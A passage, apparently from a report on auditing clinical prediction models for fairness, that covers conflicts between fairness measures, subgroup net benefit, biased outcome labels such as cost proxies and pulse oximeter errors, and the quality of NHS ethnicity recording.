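where b is the slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the high scores are too high and the low ones too low. In the example the slope is exactly 1 in both groups, because the scores in each are wrong by a constant amount, which shows up in a. An auditor who looked only at slopes would find nothing wrong. The ratio can mislead too, when a model overestimates some patients' risk and underestimates others' by the same total. The safest course is to plot predicted against observed risk for each group.

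Poor calibration matters when it moves patients across the treatment threshold. At a 20% threshold it changes nothing here, because flagged patients in group B have a true risk of 31% and should be treated anyway. At a 40% threshold, a clinic using the model would wrongly treat all 260 of them. Net benefit in group B would be −0.04, which is worse than treating nobody, but it would still be positive in group A.

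### Why equal error rates and equal predictive value conflict

The gap in positive predictive value in the example follows from the difference in disease rates, and no improvement short of eliminating false alarms would remove it while the error rates stayed equal. The arithmetic is easiest in odds:

odds that a flagged patient is ill = odds of disease in the group × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

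In both groups the model's true positive rate is 0.80 and its false positive rate is 0.20, a ratio of 4. Multiplying the odds of disease by this ratio gives the odds of disease after a positive result. The odds of disease are 200 to 800 in group A and 100 to 900 in group B. After a positive result they are 1 in group A, a probability of 50%, and 0.44 in group B, a probability of 31%. If the ratio is the same in two groups but the odds of disease differ, the probability of disease after a positive result must differ too.

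If two groups have different rates of an outcome and a score has the same positive predictive value in both, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be the same across the groups. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, published this result in 2017 in a paper about scores that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. The result applies only to models that correctly identify some cases and produce some false positives. A model with no false positives has a positive predictive value of 100% in every group, so its false negative rates can also be equal.

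Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result in 2016 for scores without a threshold. Unless the groups have equal rates of the outcome or the model predicts perfectly, three conditions cannot all hold: the scores are calibrated within each group, patients with the outcome have the same average score in each group, and so do patients without it. The two-score model fails the first condition but meets the other two; patients with the disease, for example, average 34% in both groups. If the developer corrects each group's scores to match its true risks, flagged patients get 50% in group A and 31% in group B, and the rest get 5.9% and 2.7%. The model is then calibrated, but patients with the disease average 41% in group A and 25% in group B.

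A model could still have 80% sensitivity and a 50% positive predictive value in both groups if its false positives in group B fell from 180 to 80, but its false positive rate would then be 9% in group B and 20% in group A. The conflict is small when disease rates are close. With rates of 10% and 11% and the same error rates as before, the predictive values would be 31% and 33%. In many health comparisons, disease rates differ by much more. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues cite evidence that type 2 diabetes is three to five times as common in minority ethnic communities in the UK as in the rest of the population.

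Someone has to decide which inequality matters more, which *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls a policy choice. A supplier that advertises its model as fair should have to state which measure of fairness it used. A hospital that finds unequal predictive values should check whether disease rates differ between the groups before it attributes the inequality to the model.

### Sixty-three measures, few of them tested

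The measures above are a small sample. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases for work published from 2014 to 2024 and found 63 fairness measures in 42 papers. An earlier preprint, from 2025, counted 62 measures in 41 papers. Nearly half the papers came from AI research, and researchers often tested their measures on reoffending or credit scores. Only 19 of the 63 measures were designed for health care, and few had much clinical validation. Most came without confidence intervals, which matter a lot when one group is small.

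Matos and colleagues sorted the measures into those they recommend under stated conditions, those to use with caution and those to avoid. They recommend comparing AUROC between groups if the auditor also compares calibration, which fits the example, where AUROC alone shows nothing wrong. They advise against reporting equalised odds as a single number, because it is unclear how to combine two kinds of error, and suggest giving sensitivity and the false positive rate side by side. They also advise against comparing overall accuracy, which gives a missed cancer and a needless scan equal weight. These grades are the reviewers' judgement, as they did not test the measures on data. They also left the words "bias", "parity" and "disparity" out of their search, so they may have missed some measures.

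The reviewers would rather have every group reach a minimum acceptable standard than have all groups score the same. They point out that a drop in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80 may have very different clinical consequences from a drop from 0.70 to 0.60. A minimum is easier for a hospital to act on than strict equality because it identifies the group that needs attention. But somebody has to set the minimum, and a minimum sensitivity of 80% would allow a model with 95% in one group and 81% in another. Matos and colleagues accept that a group that benefits less may still have a legitimate complaint. They add that such a group may be the first to lose out as a model ages, and cite a model for pneumonia after surgery in US veterans whose accuracy fell further for Black patients than for White patients over ten years.

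Many developers do not choose a fairness measure at all. The review *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 45 prominent papers, found in a November 2023 search, on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness measure.

### Subgroup net benefit and the problem of levelling down

Only one of the 63 measures was explicitly about clinical usefulness. This was subgroup net benefit, the proposal by Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues. They start from a defect in ordinary net benefit. A policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, although it leaves far more untreated illness in a group where the disease is common. Their formula therefore starts from the group's health before anyone uses the model:

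subgroup net benefit = (1 − rate of the outcome) + λ × net benefit

The term λ is the treatment's effectiveness, from 0 for no effect to 1 for a complete cure. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest setting λ to the treatment's relative risk reduction. A group scores 1 if nobody in it has the outcome, and 0 if everybody has it and nobody is treated.

With λ set at 0.58, the value chosen for a diabetes-prevention programme, group A in the example rises from 0.80 without the model to 0.87 with it, and group B rises from 0.90 to 0.92. The model reduces inequality on this measure, because the gap between the groups shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05.

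Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested subgroup net benefit on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a research database, with a model that predicts type 2 diabetes within five years. With no programme, the white group scored 9,801 per 10,000 people and the Asian group 9,380, a gap of 421. A model that used ethnicity as an input raised these scores to 9,808 and 9,435, which narrowed the gap by 48, or about a ninth. A version without ethnicity underestimated Asian patients' risk and gave them 32 fewer points of benefit. Calibration had already revealed the underestimate, and subgroup net benefit estimated its effect on health.

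The measure is partly a response to fairness methods that only worsen results for the better-served group, which Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell criticised in 2023 as "levelling down". In the worked example, the model flags 32% of group A and 26% of group B. A hospital could achieve demographic parity by ignoring 60 flags in group A, chosen at random, but about 30 patients with the disease would lose their flags and nobody in group B would benefit. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found a similar effect in the diabetes data. Choosing 5% of people at random for the programme narrowed the gap between the white and Asian groups by 25 points, but left both worse off than if nobody had been chosen.

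Levelling down is a strong argument against some ways of closing a gap but a much weaker one against measuring it, since an auditor can report that a model finds fewer cancers in Black patients without asking anyone to find fewer in white patients. The argument also applies less clearly when resources are limited. If the number of scans is fixed, taking scans from one group lets another group gain. In their second test, on lung cancer screening, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues capped scans at 3% of people and varied how many went to the most deprived fifth of the population. Among the efficient ways of sharing out the scans, the choice of which group to favour changed the benefit to the most deprived fifth by 4.2 points per 10,000 and the benefit to the whole population by only 0.8.

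A more serious weakness of subgroup net benefit is that a model can appear to serve a group well because the disease is common in that group, even when it serves the group badly. Suppose that sensitivity in group A falls from 80% to 60% and nothing else changes. The model now misses 80 of the 200 patients with the disease in group A, twice the proportion it misses in group B. Net benefit in group A is 0.08, still more than double the figure for group B, and the gap in net benefit between the groups is smaller than it was without the model. An auditor who reported only this measure would describe the model as reducing inequality, yet patients in group A whose disease it missed might have grounds for an indirect discrimination claim. Auditors should therefore report sensitivity alongside subgroup net benefit, and compare the model with the best available alternative as well as with doing nothing.

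The measure also depends on assumptions about the threshold and λ, which the auditor has to choose. The formula allows a different λ for each group, but trials often include too few minority patients to estimate a separate value for them. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues reply that reasonable values are fairly easy to choose and that auditors can try a range. They concede that the method does not correct for measurement errors that affect one group more than another. For instance, if doctors underdiagnose a disease in one group, the formula will make that group look healthier than it is.

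Outside opinion of subgroup net benefit is favourable but cautious. The 2025 preprint of Matos, Van Calster and colleagues' review, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, recommended it for cases where the benefit lies in true negatives. The published version recommends it wherever there is a clear clinical reason to measure usefulness. Both versions call for more testing on real data. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues want developers to report subgroup net benefit routinely, which seems reasonable as long as it does not replace the simpler figures.

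### Two verdicts on depression in pregnancy

Two American studies of depression during and after pregnancy show how much a finding of bias can depend on the measure used. Huang, Alvernaz and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Prenatal Depression and Assessing Model Bias Using Machine Learning Models*, trained a model on records from a Chicago hospital that serves mostly low-income Black and Latina women. The model predicted which women would report marked symptoms of depression on a standard questionnaire early in pregnancy. AUROC was 0.69 for White women, 0.63 for Latina women and 0.55 for Black women, where 0.50 is no better than chance. They concluded that the model was biased against Black women.

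Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, studied 19,430 patients at a Los Angeles hospital who filled in a questionnaire shortly after giving birth. Their models were all similarly weak overall, with average AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.64. The researchers judged bias mainly by false negatives, because doctors are known to miss depression more often in women from ethnic minorities. On average, the models' false negative rate was 18 percentage points lower for minority patients than for White patients, so the researchers concluded that the models did not repeat this bias.

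Wong and colleagues attributed the disagreement with Huang's team largely to the two definitions of bias, but their measure does not count false alarms. Their models flagged minority patients 24 percentage points more often than White patients. Minority patients reported more symptoms, with odds about 1.4 to 1.5 times as high. Odds ratios of that size correspond to a difference in true rates of at most about 10 points, so many of the extra flags must have been false.

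The models and patients differed, so the comparison cannot prove that the measure alone changed the conclusion about bias. Wong and colleagues suggested that the Chicago model might also have missed fewer Black and Hispanic women than White women. The Chicago results support this for Black women. The model detected 90% of Black women with marked symptoms but only about 73% of White women with them, a figure implied by the specificity of 67% and positive predictive value of 31% that Huang and colleagues report. The model therefore looks biased against Black women on AUROC but against White women on false negatives.

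The high sensitivity came with low specificity among Black women. The model correctly cleared only 20% of those without marked symptoms and flagged the rest. In this study's data, 33% of all Black women had marked symptoms, compared with 36% of those the model flagged, so a flag gave a midwife almost no new information. Among White women, a flag raised the chance of marked symptoms from 17% to 31%.

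The figures for White women are uncertain because only 38 of them had marked symptoms. Huang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.85 for White women in the study's 2023 preprint and 0.69 in the published paper, after changing how they tested the model. The published abstract gives 0.64 for White women and 0.57 for Black women, a narrower gap than in the paper's results. The study also left out women with no symptoms or mild ones, so the rates would be different in an ordinary clinic.

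Net benefit helps settle the argument, at least roughly. Suppose a clinic uses the model to decide which women to assess for depression, and regards one missed case as nine times as bad as one unnecessary assessment, which corresponds to a 10% threshold. Based on the published percentages, the model's net benefit for Black women is about 0.24, compared with 0.25 for assessing all of them. For White women it is about 0.09, compared with 0.08 for assessing all of them. The model offers White women a small gain and Black women none, despite its 90% sensitivity. A clinic with those priorities would do better to assess every Black woman than to use the model's score.

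## When the recorded outcome or measurement is itself biased

All the measures in the previous section depend on knowing which patients were ill, and auditors usually get that from the records. They check the model against an outcome label, which is the recorded event it was trained to predict, such as a diabetes code in a GP's system. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, more of that group's labels will be wrong, and a model can pass every test against the records while failing the patients whom nobody diagnosed.

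Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 people with a disease, and doctors have diagnosed 90 in group A and 60 in group B. A model flags 80% of the diagnosed people but only 20% of the undiagnosed, because their records contain fewer tests, visits and prescriptions.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed | 90 | 60 |
| Diagnosed and flagged (80%) | 72 | 48 |
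| Undiagnosed and flagged (20%) | 2 | 8 |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 74% | 56% |

Recorded sensitivity is equal in the two groups, but the model misses 44 ill people in group B and 26 in group A. The records also count the 8 people with undiagnosed disease it flags in group B as false positives. A better model that flagged 80% of everyone with the disease would still have a recorded sensitivity of 80% but would have 32 of these apparent false positives in group B, so an auditor relying on the records would prefer the worse model.

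Calibration fails in the same way. If each group has 1,000 members, a model that matches the records perfectly will predict an average risk of 9% in group A and 6% in group B, although 10% of each group is ill.

### How much illness the records miss

Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared blood test results with GP and hospital records for 186,449 UK Biobank participants. UK Biobank tested everyone's blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor thought they needed it. The records showed no diagnosis or treatment for 19% of people with blood sugar in the diabetes range, 32% of those with poor kidney function and 62% of those with anaemia. Five years later, about a fifth of the unrecorded diabetes group and more than two-thirds of the unrecorded anaemia group still had neither on record.

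They then trained models on the same patient information, some to predict recorded diagnoses and others to predict the blood results. They used each model to select the 10% of undiagnosed people who most needed a test. The models trained on diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with disease-range results than the models trained on blood results.

For diabetes, the whole difference was among non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses flagged 32% of those with unrecorded diabetes-range blood sugar, and the model trained on blood results flagged 89%. The second model did so by flagging 74% of all non-white participants without a diagnosis, compared with 26% for the first, and only about 3% of those flagged by either model had a diabetes-range result. Part of the gain may also be an artefact of the test, HbA1c, which tends to read higher in South Asian and Black people than in white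 people with the same blood sugar.

Health records sometimes capture a disease more completely in minority groups than in the majority. Among people with anaemia, 57% of non-White participants already had a record of it, compared with 36% of White participants, and people in the most deprived areas were more likely to have one than those in the least deprived. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in kidney disease, women had about 30% lower odds of a urine test than men. Non-White patients had about 50% higher odds than White patients, perhaps because they had other illnesses that the analysis left out. An auditor needs evidence about the particular disease before deciding which group the labels disadvantage.

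A model is more affected by wrong labels in one group when it can tell the groups apart. In an experiment in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers relabelled 25% of one group's positive images as negative, trained models on the altered data and tested them on correct labels. Performance for that group worsened as the groups became easier to distinguish. A model that cannot distinguish the groups can learn what the disease looks like from the correctly labelled group and apply that to everyone.

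Using ethnicity as an input improved the diabetes predictions in the net-benefit study, but it also lets a model learn that doctors diagnose a group less often. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicted a doctor's diagnosis of diabetes from age, ethnicity and body mass index. When checked against blood tests as well as diagnoses, the model underestimated risk in every group, most of all in Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

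Adding more patients from the disadvantaged group to the training data may not help when the recorded outcome is biased. In experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), mislabelling some of a disadvantaged group's positive cases harmed fairness considerably more than cutting the group's share of the data.

### Health cost as a proxy for need

Sometimes the label is accurate but describes the wrong thing, because developers cannot directly measure what they care about and use another event, called a proxy outcome, instead. The best-known case is a commercial American algorithm that *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied at a large academic hospital. The hospital used it to choose patients with complex needs for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically,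 and doctors considered those above the 55th.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted patients' medical costs for the following year about equally well for the 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients in the study, so it would have passed an audit of its cost predictions. But at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. The health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, so the algorithm ranked Black patients below White patients who were no sicker.

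The study's most prominent figure is easy to misread. Its abstract says that remedying the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. They did not get it by changing the label. When they trained new models on different labels, the changes were smaller:

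| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, although all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if staff had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on 3.7 million patients, and a new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%.

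Counting chronic conditions improves on cost, but the count still depends on diagnoses. If doctors underdiagnosed the Black patients, even the 26.7% is too low. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) argues more generally that removing bias on one proxy may leave bias on others, and proposes combining several proxies in a statistical model of the unobserved outcome.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used the same hospital data to challenge the practice of giving a model every available input. Extra inputs can improve a model's predictions of the proxy but worsen its predictions of need. For instance, living near a specialist clinic might raise a patient's costs without making the patient sicker, and a developer who tests only against cost would keep that input.

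### Emergency admission in NHS scores

NHS risk scores more often predict emergency hospital admission than cost, and Scotland's SPARRA score is one that predicts admission. Hospitals record admissions reliably, and an admission counts whether or not the diagnosis is correct. If a service only wants to prevent admissions, admission is the right outcome to predict. It becomes a proxy when staff read the score as a measure of who is sickest or most needs help.

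People with the same illness can have very different chances of admission. Someone who lives alone may be admitted when a person with a carer at home would not be. Poor access to a GP can turn a manageable problem into an emergency, which raises a group's scores, while distrust of hospitals or difficulty calling for help lowers them. Good care also hides need, because a patient whose GP keeps severe heart failure under control may never be admitted.

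The American hospital data suggest that, at least in that setting, emergency use is a better proxy for need than total cost. Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients and made nearly twice as many emergency visits, but cost only 12% more. All these patients had insurance but may still have faced charges and other barriers, so the size of the gap cannot be assumed to be the same in the NHS. An auditor of an NHS admission score should compare patients with the same score using a measure other than admission, such as blood pressure, kidney function or number of illnesses. If one group is consistently sicker at the same score, the score understates its need.

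### Pulse oximeters

A biased measurement can affect a model's inputs, its outcome label or both. Pulse oximeters tend to read too high on darker skin, where melanin absorbs some of their light. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) compared oximeter readings with blood samples in US data. The readings were too high by an average of 1.7 percentage points overall, 2.6 in Black patients and 2.5 in Asian patients.

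In the newest UK study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip devices that the NHS had given to COVID-19 patients to use at home. They paired 11,018 oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements from 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity. At the same true oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

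That small difference matters because many decisions fall close to a threshold. NHS guidance told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When patients' true level was 92% or below, the devices still read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements on light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin, depending on the model. False alarms were less common on dark skin.

The usual accuracy test for oximeters does not reveal this bias because it averages the size of all errors, most of which are random, so the result barely changes with skin tone. The current international standard relies on that test, requires testing on only 10 people and does not mention skin tone. Martin and colleagues also point out that draft US guidance would accept a difference of 1.5 points, the top of the range they found.

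Their patients were critically ill, and poor circulation can make the error worse, so the gap may be different in people at home. They did not test the oximeters that hospitals use. Even so, a model that predicts deterioration from oxygen readings will probably underestimate risk in darker-skinned patients if the oximeters supplying those readings have similar errors. A fixed correction by ethnicity would not fix this, because the error varies with the device and the true oxygen level, and people in one ethnic category have many different skin tones. This range of skin tones also means that an audit by ethnicity may understate the gap.

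Oximeter errors can also bias the recorded outcome. Sleep clinics often count a breathing disturbance towards a diagnosis of sleep apnoea only if the patient's oxygen reading drops by enough. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a study of two American cohorts by Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues, in which about 20% fewer disturbances met that criterion in Black participants than in white ones. The researchers found no comparable gap when they used heart rate instead. A model that took oximeter readings as inputs and was judged against oximeter-based diagnoses could look accurate in Black patients because the same error affected both.

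It is less certain how much pulse oximeter errors change treatment. DHSC's *Equity in Medical Devices* (2023) found US studies that linked the errors to delayed treatment and death in Black patients but did not show that the errors were the cause. It found no NHS study showing an effect on care. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used causal methods on two large US intensive care datasets and found that the errors had minimal effect on who was put on a ventilator. This finding may not apply to patients using a fingertip device at home, who cannot check their oxygen with a blood sample as intensive care staff can.

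### Checking the label

Auditors have several ways to test a label, and each can introduce errors of its own.

In a **chart review**, clinicians read the full notes of a sample of patients from each group and decide who had the disease. This catches coding mistakes, such as a diagnosis that a doctor described in a letter but nobody coded. It cannot catch a disease that left no trace in the notes. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) compared software's "no finding" labels for 1,200 radiology reports with a radiologist's judgement, group by group. A reviewer who sees only the written report will miss whatever its author missed on the scan.

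**Alternative outcomes.** The auditor repeats the comparison with an outcome that is likely to have different errors. The chest X-ray researchers tried length of hospital stay and found differences between age groups, but could not tell whether these came from bad labels or from hospitals treating older patients differently. Wong and colleagues used questionnaires in place of recorded diagnoses of postnatal depression, but the questionnaires are also biased. In earlier studies, low-income Black women in US cities reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses. Wong and colleagues argue that a clinic can correct for this bias by lowering the cut-off, which is easier than correcting for missing diagnoses.

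Blood results, body measurements and deaths do not depend on a doctor recognising a disease, but routine records contain blood results mainly for patients someone decided to test. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* (Campbell, Bose and Masino, 2024) defined childhood obesity by measured weight and height, and only 4,843 of its 49,694 matched pairs of children had the measurements the study required. A research cohort that tests everyone avoids this problem, but its volunteers tend to be healthier than the public. A single result can also be misleading. Among UK Biobank participants whose first result was in the anaemia range and who still had no record of anaemia when retested, only 26% were in that range again. Death records are nearly complete, but deaths reflect treatment as well as illness.

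Testing a random sample of undiagnosed patients would avoid most of these problems, but it is expensive. About 0.7% of white UK Biobank participants with no record of diabetes had blood sugar in the diabetes range. At that rate, finding 100 such people would take about 14,000 blood tests.

To correct for uneven testing statistically, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues estimated the unknown true stage of each patient's kidney disease from the timing and results of urine tests and the stage at which doctors made the diagnosis. They then filled in the diagnoses that patients would probably have received if doctors had tested everyone at the rate of a well-monitored group. A standard model predicted too few cases in people without diabetes when compared with these filled-in diagnoses, with an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.55. Removing ethnicity, sex and deprivation from the model did not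 change the ratio, but training on the filled-in diagnoses brought it to 1.01.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same method produced the outcomes used for both training and checking. Simulations are a fairer test because the researchers knew the true outcomes. In the simulations, the correction reduced the ratio in the underdiagnosed group from 1.34 to 1.01 when its assumptions held, but only from 1.33 to 1.20 when the tests missed one in ten early cases.

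An auditor with no better data can still report a range. In the worked example, with 60% of the ill people in group B diagnosed, true sensitivity is 48% if the model flags none of the undiagnosed and 80% if it flags them as often as the diagnosed. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, propose a more formal version that models how the recorded outcome differs from the true one. The method improves predictions when there is good outside evidence about that difference. Otherwise, it shows how far the results depend on guesses, and so whether the auditor knows enough to call the model fair.

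## How NHS records describe ethnicity, sex and disability

Auditors comparing groups of patients identify each patient's group from the same records that supply the outcome label. NHS staff record sex for almost everyone. They record ethnicity for most people, but often wrongly, and disability only in scattered places.

### Which ethnic categories the NHS uses

Official guidance leaves the choice of ethnic category to the patient. NHS England's *Ethnicity Recording Improvement Plan* distinguishes race, which sorts people mainly by physical traits such as skin colour, from ethnicity, which can also reflect ancestry, language, culture and national identity.

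Patients choose their ethnicity from a list that varies between services. Hospital data use 16 categories from the 2001 census and GP data use 18 from the 2011 census, while the 2021 census offered 19. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* (Razieh, Powell and colleagues, 2025) describes the differences. An Arab or Irish Traveller patient has a category in GP data but not in hospital data, where staff must use a vaguer one. Roma people have a category only in the census. The census puts Chinese people in its Asian group, but NHS data put them under "Other", so two audits that report results for "Asian" patients may cover different people.

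GP staff can also enter much more specific codes. Pineda-Moncusí, Allery and colleagues (2024), in *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records*, found 489 ethnicity codes in the GP coding system, 255 of which appeared in at least one patient's record. Some codes name a religion, a language or a region. NHS England converts the codes into the shorter list, but the researchers could not trace how it had chosen the conversions and doubted some of them. It puts codes for "Black East African Asian/Indo-Caribbean", for example, under "any other Asian background".

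Some groups have no category on any of the lists, so an auditor cannot use the ethnicity field to calculate a model's sensitivity for Somali, Sikh or Jewish patients. Even the "Gypsy or Irish Traveller" category combines several peoples, including Romany Gypsies, Irish Travellers and Welsh Gypsies (Friends, Families and Travellers, *GSS ethnicities consultation APPG submission*, 2026).

The Government Statistical Service (2025), which sets common standards for official statistics, asked the public which categories to add and received requests for more than 180. By October 2026 it had narrowed these to Jewish, Kurdish, Latin American, Sikh, Somali, Ukrainian and separate entries for Gypsies and for Irish Travellers, and it may still reject any of them. It plans to publish the new standard in spring 2027. New categories will let auditors examine more groups but make comparisons over time harder.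 If many Sikh patients move out of the "Indian" category, a change in a model's results for Indian patients could come from the new categories rather than the model.

As with pulse oximeters, an audit by ethnicity can understate a gap that depends on skin tone, and NHS records have no standard field for skin tone. Suppose a model that reads photographs of moles finds 90% of cancers on lighter skin and 60% on darker skin. If half the cancers in an ethnic group are on darker skin, an audit by ethnicity will show a 75% detection rate for the group and miss the lower rate on darker skin. An auditor of such a model should measure skin tone directly.

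### How complete the ethnicity field is

Most GP practices ask for ethnicity when a patient registers, but the patient can leave the question blank. Razieh and colleagues note that GP and hospital staff sometimes assume a patient's ethnicity without asking, or copy an earlier entry that was itself assumed. *Exploring Ethnicity Data Use and Gaps in Health Care* (Butt and Cooper Stubbs, 2025) reports a survey in which fewer than a third of organisations trained the people who collect ethnicity data, although the survey had only 37 respondents.

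Pineda-Moncusí and colleagues measured how completely ethnicity was recorded for 61.8 million people registered with GPs in England. GP records alone gave an ethnicity for 83.3% of them. Adding hospital admissions data raised this to 93.9%.

The remaining 6.1% were younger and healthier than average, and 59% of them were male. About 9% of people aged 18 to 29 had no usable entry, compared with under 4% of people in their seventies and only 2.6% of people with a diabetes diagnosis. An audit of a model for people with diabetes would therefore exclude few patients, but an audit of a model that looks for early illness in young men would exclude a larger share of its intended patients.

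Completeness also depends on where the patient was treated. NHS England analysed records from 2023/24:

| Type of care | Records with a valid ethnic category, NHS providers | Same, independent providers of NHS care |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient | 86.1% | 51.8% |
| Emergency | 84.3% | 51.5% |
| Outpatient | 77.1% | 30.6% |
| Community | 71.6% | 51.6% |
| Mental health | 74.6% | 69.3% |

Ethnicity has been recorded less completely in inpatient, emergency and outpatient data since 2020. More than two-thirds of records for NHS outpatients at private clinics lack the patient's ethnicity, so an auditor testing a model on this group would have to discard those records or find the ethnicity elsewhere.

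Missing ethnicity entries take three forms. Code Z, "not stated", is for patients who declined to answer. Code 99, "not known", is for patients who were not asked or could not reply, for instance because they were unconscious. Some records have no valid code. Staff do not use the codes consistently, so a high share of Z codes does not prove that patients refused.

Missing codes are also more common in some groups than others. *Quality of ethnicity data within Scottish health records and implications of misclassification* compared the records with census answers. In accident and emergency records, 18.5% of African, Caribbean or Black patients had a "not known" code, the highest share of any broad group. Dropping patients without a recorded ethnicity would disproportionately exclude the people an ethnicity audit most needs to include.

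Filling gaps in GP ethnicity records from hospital data can create a different error when the model predicts hospital admission. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in one ethnic group are admitted during the study. GP records give an ethnicity for 80% of both those admitted and those not admitted, so the auditor starts with 800 people and 80 admissions, a rate of 10%. Hospital staff then record the ethnicity of the other 20 people admitted, which raises the totals to 820 people and 100 admissions, a rate of 12.2%. A model that correctly gave everyone a 10% risk would seem to have predicted 82 admissions when 100 happened. To avoid this, the auditor should use only ethnicity entries made before the model scored the patient.

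### How often the entry is right

Razieh and colleagues linked NHS records to the answers that 51.3 million people in England gave in the 2021 census. For each ethnic category in the NHS records, they calculated what share of the people recorded under it had chosen the same category in the census. They checked GP records, hospital records, a dataset that merges the two, and records from the NHS's talking therapy service.

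| Category in the NHS record | Share with the same category in the census |
|---|---|
| White British | 96% or more |
| Bangladeshi | 93% or more |
| Pakistani | 87% or more |
| Indian | 83% or more |
| Chinese | 80% or more |
| Black African, Black Caribbean | 70% to 86% |
| Mixed categories | 75% or less |
| Any other ethnic group | 25% or less |
| Other Black | 19% or less |
| Gypsy or Irish Traveller | 6% or less |

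An auditor can therefore have some confidence in a result for Bangladeshi patients and very little in one for "Other Black" patients. The Strategy Unit (2026), an NHS analysis team, compared NHS datasets with the census and found that staff record "any other" categories more often than people choose them. *Qualitative interviews to understand methods and systems used to collect ethnicity information* summarises an earlier comparison with the 2011 census, which produced much the same ranking, with agreement below 16% for "Other Black".

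Miscoding affects small groups most, because a low error rate among everyone else can add as many wrong records as there are real members. Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 is a Gypsy or Irish Traveller, and staff enter that code by mistake for 1 in 1,000 of all other patients. Even if staff code every real member correctly, about half the patients with the code will not belong to the group. Records also miss real members. In the Scottish study, hospital and emergency records identified fewer than 2.5% of the people who had described themselves as Gypsy/Traveller in the census. Razieh and colleagues report that miscoding in the Scottish records hid this group's high risk of severe COVID-19.

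The census is an imperfect standard because parents answer for children, about 3% of people do not take part, and people change how they describe themselves, especially those in Mixed and Other groups. Some of the disagreement must come from patients who honestly gave different answers at different times, but that can hardly explain agreement as low as 6%.

With only five broad ethnic groups, agreement was at least 88% for White, Asian and Black patients in every dataset, because most errors fall within a broad group, such as recording an African patient as "Other Black". But broad groups hide differences between, say, Indian and Bangladeshi patients.

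### When records conflict

Many patients have more than one ethnicity in their records. Pineda-Moncusí and colleagues found conflicting ethnic categories for 19% of patients with an ethnicity entry in hospital admissions data, or 38% if "not stated" counts as a category. NHS England looked at people who appeared in more than one national dataset in 2023/24 with a valid code. Of these, 44% had the same ethnicity every time, 31% had some matching entries, and 26% had a different ethnicity each time.

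Those figures look much worse than the one in *Completeness, agreement, and representativeness of ethnicity recording* (Shiekh, Harley and colleagues, 2023), which found that GP and hospital records agreed for 93.3% of patients. Much of the difference probably comes from how agreement was counted. NHS England's 44% excludes a patient with nine matching entries and one different one, even though almost any method of choosing between the entries would assign that patient the right ethnicity.

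When a patient's records give different ethnicities, an auditor needs a rule for choosing one. NHS England uses the most recent entry, while the government's Office for Health Improvement and Disparities uses the most frequent. Razieh and colleagues found that the most frequent entry agreed with the census more often, particularly for Irish, Mixed and Other patients. In GP data, however, it left 5.6% of people with an unresolved tie, compared with 0.3% for the most recent entry.

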